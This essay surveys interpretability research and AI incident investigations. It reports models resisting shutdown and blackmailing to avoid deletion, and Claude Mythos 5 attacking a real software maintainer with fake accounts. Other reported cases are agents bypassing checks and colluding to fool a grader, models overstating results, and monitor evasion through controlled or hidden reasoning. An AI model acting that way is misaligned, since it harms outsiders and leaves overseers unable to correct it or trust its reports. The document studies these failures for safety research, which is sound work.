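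Goodfire says the method worked well at removing hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. The company was surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the newly trained model. The essay doesn't quantify the improvement, so readers can't compare it with simpler approaches, such as rewarding answers that a fact-checker approves. Even with a frozen copy, the model could still cheat by learning a style of writing that the probe misclassifies as accurate, and only checking the facts themselves would rule that out.

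Using internal measurements in training can make them less trustworthy as tests, which is why Dario Amodei wants to keep his "MRI" out of training. Goodfire suggests using lightweight tools for training and different, more thorough ones for testing. It concedes that this would protect the test only to the extent that the two sets of tools have different blind spots.

### Can the score improve while understanding doesn't?

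Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but get credit only when a metric improves. Simpler methods often improve the metric more, so the research that survives is whatever beat those methods, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works. Yogesh's main example is the plain-language descriptions of activations, because nobody can trace a sentence back to a particular part of the activation, and the sentence may describe reasoning that never happened.

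The criticism is fair when the number is a reconstruction score. DeepMind's team improved these scores for sparse autoencoders without learning much about what the autoencoders were good for, and the descriptions of Qwen's activations became less truthful as the score rose. But DeepMind's team wants proxy tasks because it no longer trusts reconstruction scores.

The team admits that proxy tasks can mislead too. It imagines a lie detector that catches a model only when the model thinks something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such cases and still miss every lie told without such a thought. The work on Sonnet 4.5 had a similar risk. If Anthropic's researchers had chosen steering vectors by how much misbehaviour they produced, they would have measured their own ability to make the model misbehave. Jack Lindsey, whose team did that work, is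 wary of focusing too much on proxy tasks during a project and finds them most useful as a final check.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing understanding directly. Orgad and colleagues would judge an explanation by whether it leads people to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, and whether those decisions turn out well. The persona feature does fairly well by this standard, because a developer who saw it rise would have reason to inspect her training data before any test failed. The plain-language descriptions help researchers decide what to investigate, but they are poor evidence of whether a hint caused an answer.

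A commenter on DeepMind's essay has a different worry, that research directed at chosen goals will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team agrees that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks the field already has more such researchers than it needs.

The most serious difficulty is that the North Star concerns future models, while the proxy task uses current ones. Suppose a steering vector stops today's model from recognising tests, but nobody knows why it works. A developer deciding whether to rely on it for the next model has to guess whether that model shares the properties that make the vector work.

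## Can investigators find out why a model misbehaved?

A developer who stops a bad behaviour without learning what caused it faces the same uncertainty, because she can't tell whether her fix will work on the next model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was only trying to speed up the system, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter.

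The deletion could have at least four causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Why the model deleted the code | What the developer should change |
|---|---|
| It misunderstood what the code was for | Its permissions, so that a person approves deletions |
| Its instructions conflicted | The instructions |
| Training had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means | The grading of those training tasks |
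| It had a lasting aim of avoiding oversight | Its training and its access, and perhaps the decision to use it at all |

Rewriting the instructions wouldn't fix a fault in the grading, and the next model trained on the same tasks could learn the same behaviour.

The post calls this inquiry model forensics. It distinguishes a mistake, where the model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the model knowingly goes against the user's intent. A full root-cause investigation also covers how training produced the tendency.

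### Testing rival explanations

The shutdown script that Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled is a simple case. Its instructions had told it to allow the shutdown, so it might seem to have wanted to stay running. Neel Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan tested that conclusion in three steps:

1. They proposed rival causes. The model might want to preserve itself, or it might be unsure whether finishing the problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown.
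2. They changed one condition, adding a statement that the shutdown instruction took priority.
3. They compared the result with what each cause predicted. A model determined to survive should still have resisted at least some of the time, while a confused one should have complied. It always complied.

This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in that setting. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that a clear order overrides, and it doesn't cover every model. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research found that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to.

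Confusion doesn't always explain misbehaviour, as the forum post shows with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers asked it to add an automatic check to some software and save the change. The check found many old errors, which blocked the save. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by getting around the block instead of fixing the errors. It often remarked that fixing them would be a lot of work.

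Kimi cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which it would sometimes have been expected to do if it had thought that was the right approach to the task. The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding work.

The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove of its cheating. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it knew, they expected it to choose a narrow review more often after cheating, but it didn't. Kimi might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice, so the researchers describe the result only as a lack of evidence for misalignment.

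The post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Poor instructions explain much of that behaviour, but 18% is still a high rate.

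We can't infer from these ten cases how often worrying behaviour is innocent, because they were collected in the post to show that it can be. Innocent motives can also lead to dangerous behaviour. In one of the cases, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because it was too eager to finish its users' tasks. Within months, a similar eagerness seems to have led a later model in the series to attack a stranger.

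### Why did Claude Mythos 5 attack a real person?

In July 2026, the UK's AISI was testing whether models could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. It had given the models internet access and switched off their safeguards against hacking. AISI found that in ten of 122 runs, a model had acted against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 were by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

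Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it may have mistaken a real person for a simulated one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers were still unsure in August how far the model had believed this.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In each replay, they either let the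 model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. After the team added about four pieces of information, the model usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 pieces in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the team also added a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, it still continued in three of 25.

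An honest mistake is an unlikely explanation, because in the replays the model kept attacking even when it could explain what was wrong with doing so. The explicit order did have a large effect. Mythos 5 seems to have usually treated a direct prohibition as a decisive reason not to attack, while not treating harm to a stranger that way. A developer who fixed the problem by adding prohibitions would have to think of each one in advance.

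### Reasoning towards a convenient answer

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited the presence of an instruction file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026, which was the actual year.

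All of these bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. Mythos 5 also made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and thinks the motive was probably to complete the task. But the direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and mistaken arguments would tend to conclude that the maintainer was simulated, whatever caused them. A replay with a simulated maintainer could show whether Mythos 5 also makes mistakes that would stop it from completing its task.

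To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the team built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't try, they recorded the main reason it gave in its chain of thought.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
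| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult. A developer who looked only at the scores would miss this difference. A more capable model with the same attitude as GPT-5.5 might attack, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack more often.

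The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is harder to explain. They suspected far more often than Mythos 5 did that their alignment was being tested, so AISI can't say how much of the improvement comes from better motives. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

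AISI suspects that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. It couldn't test this, because it had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### What Anthropic could see and AISI couldn't

On the same day as AISI, Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty.

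A month earlier, Anthropic had examined four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September, admitting it had relied too heavily on "what Claude said it believed".

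Replays again showed that similar misbehaviour can have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public collection that programmers download from. When given evidence that the setting was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer rules about authorised targets might have prevented the first incident but probably not the second.

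A third model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time, so the apparent good judgement in the original transcript was luck.

Anthropic also had evidence that an outsider would struggle to get. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This supports the idea that the task had biased the model's reading of the evidence. Measurements of the model's activations also weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

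The search for a cause in training was less successful. Anthropic looked through its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. That counts somewhat against AISI's suspicion that training rewarded it, although the tendency could have arisen at an earlier stage or in a form that Anthropic's measure missed. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the problem, but adding more training tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

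It also can't be sure how well the remedy works. In Anthropic's simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models delivered malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two tests are built differently and count different things, but such a large gap between their results for the newer models is a reason not to treat any one figure as a model's rate of misbehaviour.

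### The Hugging Face reviews

About 700 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a benchmark took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI at first said that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were already confident that no honest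 solution existed.

The remedy depends on what the agents want. Better protection for the answers would stop agents that want to steal them, but agents that want to fool a grader would still have a reason to attack. Removing impossible tasks from the benchmark would weaken that reason.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. By the forum post's definition, this was misalignment rather than a mistake. The evidence comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, a kind of evidence that misled Anthropic about Mythos 5. But here the agents admitted they were doing something wrong, which is usually better evidence than reasoning that excuses the behaviour.

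The review couldn't establish how training had produced these motives. It covered only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, not earlier incidents during training. The researchers couldn't run the model most involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Without that model, nobody could replay the incident under changed conditions, as AISI did with Mythos 5. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) judged that OpenAI's own technical report left most of the important questions unanswered.

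### METR's proposal for independent investigations

In July, before that review, METR proposed more thorough investigations. It wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, documents 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes them as cases in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived the people running them, or both. The problem isn't confined to one company, but the count alone doesn't show how common it is, because it doesn't include the tasks agents carried out without incident.

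As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. Then they would look for the root cause, asking whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also check whether the developer's planned fix would address that cause.

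To find out why a model misbehaved, investigators would need to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or the systems where the incident happened, and interview staff. They would also need to search the training data with automatic classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents happened during training.

A search like that can find only correlations, so METR suggests testing for causes with ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of tests, and investigators suspect a group of badly graded coding tasks. They retrain it without those tasks, and the rate falls to 10%. They should also retrain it without an equal number of randomly chosen tasks, in case less training of any kind would have had the same effect. Because training runs also vary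 by chance, they should repeat each version several times.

This is the most direct way to answer the question that AISI and the Hugging Face reviewers had to leave open, but it may not give a clear answer. If many parts of training each contribute a little, removing any one of them will hardly change the result, and we would expect Anthropic's failure to find a single root cause.

### Can AI agents do the investigating?

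People can't read all the evidence in these cases. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier, smaller search by AI agents had missed one of the four because a set of transcripts was overlooked.

Finding an incident is easier than explaining it. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a model with a planted goal, the same model that human teams had investigated in the hidden-goal audit. Working alone, the agent identified the root cause in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Those investigations had a known right answer,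 which a real incident may not have.

An AI investigator can also be too lenient. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the Hugging Face incident. One analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second agent, asked to check that description, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the act. The researchers had no specific evidence that either agent was covering for the attackers, but a misleading summary is a problem whatever its cause.

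AI agents are therefore useful for sorting through transcripts and suggesting causes to test. At these success rates, a developer shouldn't accept an agent's explanation until somebody has checked it with a replay or an ablation.

### Cost and confidentiality

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six-day Hugging Face review used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing at list prices, and repeatedly retraining a leading model would cost far more. According to the forum post, forensic work is so laborious that many false alarms would make it impractical.

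Investigations take a lot of resources, which is a good reason to limit their number but not to abandon them. METR would reserve full inquiries for the most serious cases and use narrower ones to publish basic facts sooner. Researchers could also try ablations on smaller models or on the last stages of training, though the results might not carry over to the full model. Replays take fewer resources, provided the developer has kept the model, the transcript and a copy of the files the model was working on.

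Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Training data and methods are among a company's most valuable secrets, and every outsider who sees them adds to the risk of a leak. METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Companies have found ways to share more than they used to. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation read the unredacted Mythos 5 transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. Anthropic signed an agreement that lets METR investigate its four incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. In October 2026, it gave METR's researchers access to its internal systems similar to its own staff's (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). Apollo Research's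 *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this kind of access during development, because tests of a finished model could not have caught something like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier.

Access doesn't make investigators independent if the company controls what they can publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face review. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*), but it didn't, and it removed nothing. In both cases the reviewers published a statement about redactions, which at least lets readers know whether something important is missing. But a company can decline to invite reviewers back, and it has most reason to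 do so when they trace the misbehaviour to how it trained the model.

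## Will explanations of today's models hold for stronger ones?

Researchers can only explain existing models, but the argument for control is mostly about more powerful models that haven't been built yet. If explanations of today's models don't hold for those, the research could still help fix today's failures, but it would do little to help control stronger models, which is its main motivation.

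### Two reasons to trust a method on the next model

A developer might trust a safety method because she understands why it works and so knows what would break it, as Leo Gao recommends. Or she might trust it because it has worked on the best proxy tasks with every model so far, which is closer to Neel Nanda's approach.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an idea of how much a good record is worth. If she starts with no idea how often the method works, and it then works on k models in a row, the chance that it works on the next one is

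(k + 1)/(k + 2)

After five successes, the rule gives 6/7, or about 86%. But it assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones in whatever way matters to the method, and she can't know that from the record alone. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after releasing the model, noting that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

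In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations, and that people probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore relies on experiments, and thinks the ability to check alignment methods this way is, for now, arguably more important than the methods themselves.

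### What recurs from one model to another?

Some mechanisms do recur in models of different sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues followed the circuits for several simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that did a particular job sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and larger and smaller models used similar algorithms. Someone who had worked out the circuit in a small model would therefore know what kind of algorithm to look for in a larger one, but would still have to find the heads that carry it out.

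Individual neurons carry over less well. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points and found that 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. A list of what every neuron does would therefore mostly not apply to a newly trained model, even one of the same size.

A method for finding a mechanism can also carry over to other models when the specific mechanism doesn't. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues used the same method to find a direction that controlled refusals in each of 13 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They had to find it separately for each model.

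A model's internal organisation also changes with size. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. An explanation of how the smaller model handles French might therefore be wrong or incomplete for the larger one.

Even so, Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that models tend to converge on the same concise structures. For example, researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. If models converge because they are learning about the same world, stronger models might be easier to compare than weaker ones.

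This is more reassuring about models' knowledge than about their aims. The data largely determine the shape of the tree of life but leave a model's aims much more open. Zhong's 60 training runs, differing only in random seed, produced models with very different personas. The evidence on aims in larger models is mixed. Researchers found the persona features behind emergent misalignment in several open models, but they didn't find o3's growing reward-seeking in Olmo.

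### A safeguard that weakened within six months

Chain-of-thought monitoring provides an unusually clear test of whether findings hold for stronger models, because developers have measured it in successive models. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. It took this as good news, since a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't hide a plan from a monitor. Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, but the effect tapered off, and further post-training made models worse at it.

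OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its chain of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was also less likely to write down anything incriminating. When instructed to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

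OpenAI had to instruct the model to do these things, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors that raise the flags have become less effective, part of the drop could be misbehaviour they missed.

Someone who relied on the March results would have been too optimistic about Astra, and would have been better prepared if they had known why monitoring worked. Korbak and colleagues had explained in 2025 that models write out their reasoning partly because they need the text as working memory and partly because they tend to do so even when they don't need it. Monitoring should therefore get weaker as models need less text or learn to control what they write.

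Models now seem to be getting better both at working without written reasoning and at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can do more without written reasoning when they are better at predicting text in pre-training, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as it builds more intelligent models. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

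But no one could tell from the explanation when this would happen or how fast, so OpenAI had to measure Astra to find out. A more precise forecast may be possible. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a model's ability to work without written reasoning closely follows its perplexity, which is another way of expressing its loss. Developers can already predict loss before a large training run, so if the relationship holds, they could also estimate how much the finished model will be able to do without written reasoning.

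The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information:

I = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, there is one bit of uncertainty about its answer. If someone who reads its reasoning can predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provided about 0.53 bits. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model isn't rewarded for fooling one. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that the team had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it also helped with some ordinary models. However, reasoning that lets a reader predict a model's answer may still leave out the model's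 motive.

### Does GPT-6 Astra reason without writing?

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, a design that lets it do more reasoning internally. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

In an ordinary model, activations pass through each layer once for every token. With recurrent depth, they pass through some layers several times before the model writes the next token, so the model can do more computation without more weights. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do before it has to write out an intermediate step. Neuralese is the nickname for reasoning that stays inside the model, in a form people can't reliably read.

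The report relied on an anonymous source, and OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed it. Pachocki didn't deny it, but replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which suggests that Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems.

A factor of two could still matter. Suppose a problem takes 600 steps in a row and a model can do 100 before it has to write something down, so it needs at least five intermediate notes. A model with twice the depth would need only two, and could solve a 200-step problem without any. This fits OpenAI's assessment that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A long, complicated plot should still leave something for a monitor to read, but a short one might not.

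We can't tell how much of the drop in Astra's monitorability comes from its design. Better pre-training could have caused some of it, and *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) questions whether looping is connected to hidden chains of thought at all. The clearest test would be to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare how much each can do without writing out its reasoning.

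Loops would also make a model's internals harder to study. A neuron in a repeated layer activates several times for each token, and it might not have the same function each time.

### Many agents, unfamiliar concepts and evasion

Explaining one model may not be enough when several work together. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing explanation methods suit a single model making a single prediction, and work less well when agents plan over many steps, share a memory, use tools and build on one another's mistakes.

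Suppose one agent wrongly records in a shared file that a database is out of date. A week later, a second agent reads the note and deletes the database. A perfect account of the second agent's activations would show that it trusted the note, but the original mistake happened in another model. Investigators would need a record of which agent wrote what and which agents relied on it. Zhu and colleagues therefore want developers to make decisions traceable from when a system forms a goal to when it evaluates the result. Such records wouldn't explain why agents influence each other, such as why nearly all of Vaid's normally honest agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted.

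Stronger models may also use concepts that people don't have. A researcher who finds such a concept will probably give it the closest human label, which could be wrong in the cases that matter. There is some evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from AI. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and four grandmasters got better at positions that used them. *Because we have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model could teach people in a similar way, by estimating what a person already understands and adapting its explanations. Chess players can check a new idea by seeing whether it wins games, but nobody has an equally good check for a concept that affects whether a model obeys.

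Training a model against a detector can also stop the detector from transferring to that model. When Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model for incriminating reasoning, it kept cheating without mentioning it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a Google safety card describing a small experiment with a similar result. The same concern applies to detectors that read activations. A detector's good record on earlier models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a model trained against it.

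OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally let graders see chains of thought during some training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability in its models, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. So this mistake isn't always serious, but developers need good training records to know whether they can still trust a detector.

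### Can AI do the explaining?

Goodfire guesses in an essay that fewer than 150 people worldwide work full-time on interpretability. AI agents could do far more of this work than new recruits could. Goodfire's agents already write descriptions of neurons, and a second model can use these descriptions to predict fairly well which texts will activate each neuron.

Explaining a whole behaviour takes more judgement, because the researcher has to decide what to test and when to change her mind. Recent results on automated research are mixed:

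- OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The figure in March was 23%.
- Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested the choice of experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. A separate, fixed agent wrote the code.
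- Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results.

Agents therefore seem quite capable of running and even choosing experiments, but less capable of finding a new idea that works. The overstated results matter most here. Epoch could catch the exaggeration by measuring how well each training method performed, but an exaggerated explanation of a model's motives would be much harder to catch.

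Researchers can check explanations by testing their predictions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are right, and a test passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 190 right explanations and 80 wrong ones pass, so the share that are right rises from 20% to about 70%. But this calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are unintentional. A deceptive agent with knowledge of the test can propose wrong explanations that pass.

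As a precaution, researchers can have an older model that they have more reason to trust do the explaining, though it may miss things a stronger model would notice. According to Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, there is also evidence that models trained to explain their own computations do it better than outside models. The best explainer of a suspect model might therefore be a copy of that model. Kim and colleagues accept that their conversational method is less suitable for a model that may be deceptive. They suggest questioning it while changing its activations, so that researchers can compare its answers with the changes they made.

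Barez would judge explanations by whether they help an expert catch mistakes. He imagines a doctor who questions an AI system about a diagnosis, sees which features influenced it, and asks an agent to correct the model permanently. In one example, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and the explanation shows that it ignored the flight. Barez suggests jet lag as the more likely cause. A doctor might worry more about a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal and is more likely after a long flight. The explanation would help by drawing attention to the flight, but permanently correcting the model towards jet lag could be dangerous. Because people can misread a true explanation, someone also has to check the correction.

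Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. Huxiu's opinion piece *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Can't Let Silicon Valley's 'AI Braking' Talk Scare Us", 2026) calls this circular because it uses one system nobody understands to understand another, but concedes that scientists have often used tools before understanding them. The plan can work where people can check an answer more easily than they can find it. This is often the case for a proposed circuit, but much less often for a claim that a model has no hidden aims.

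### Is there enough time?

Dario Amodei bet on reaching his "MRI" stage between 2030 and 2035, but Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. With about a year left, it looks unlikely to meet that goal. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising when it was being tested. But their AI auditor usually missed a planted goal when it couldn't search the training data, and the researchers found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

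AI agents could bring Amodei's dates forward. Suppose the remaining research would take people eight years, and agents speed up half of it tenfold. That half would take 0.4 years instead of four, so the total would fall to 4.4 years. Even faster agents would save less than five more months, because people would still need four years to do the other half.

The same agents also speed up work on stronger models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If agents speed up both kinds of research equally, researchers will reach the MRI sooner, but they will also have to explain stronger models sooner. Interpretability will advance faster relative to work on stronger models only if developers give it a larger share of the agents' work or if it benefits more from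 automation.

### Ways to gain time

In its policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that the US government fund interpretability research through grants, prizes and tax credits, and sign research agreements with AI companies to study weaknesses that matter to national security. It also recommends that agencies prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses.

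Even modest funding could make a difference in such a small field. The main objection is that the money may go to methods that don't carry over to stronger models, or that help developers make models more capable, as Charbel-Raphaël Segerie fears. The preference for buying interpretable systems has a more immediate problem, which the memo acknowledges: there is no agreed way to rank systems by interpretability. Until there is, companies might win contracts with explanations that sound good.

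Amodei supports controls on exports of advanced chips to China partly because they could give democratic countries a clear lead, and he argues that those countries could use some of it to make interpretability work. He thinks well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years. That might be decisive if the research is nearly finished, but it wouldn't be enough if powerful AI arrives as early as he thinks it could. American companies also compete with one another, so a national lead gives none of them a reason to wait. And the controls could encourage China to develop its own chips, which would shorten the lead.

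Slowing AI development would gain time more directly. Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, which governments or outside auditors could then enforce.

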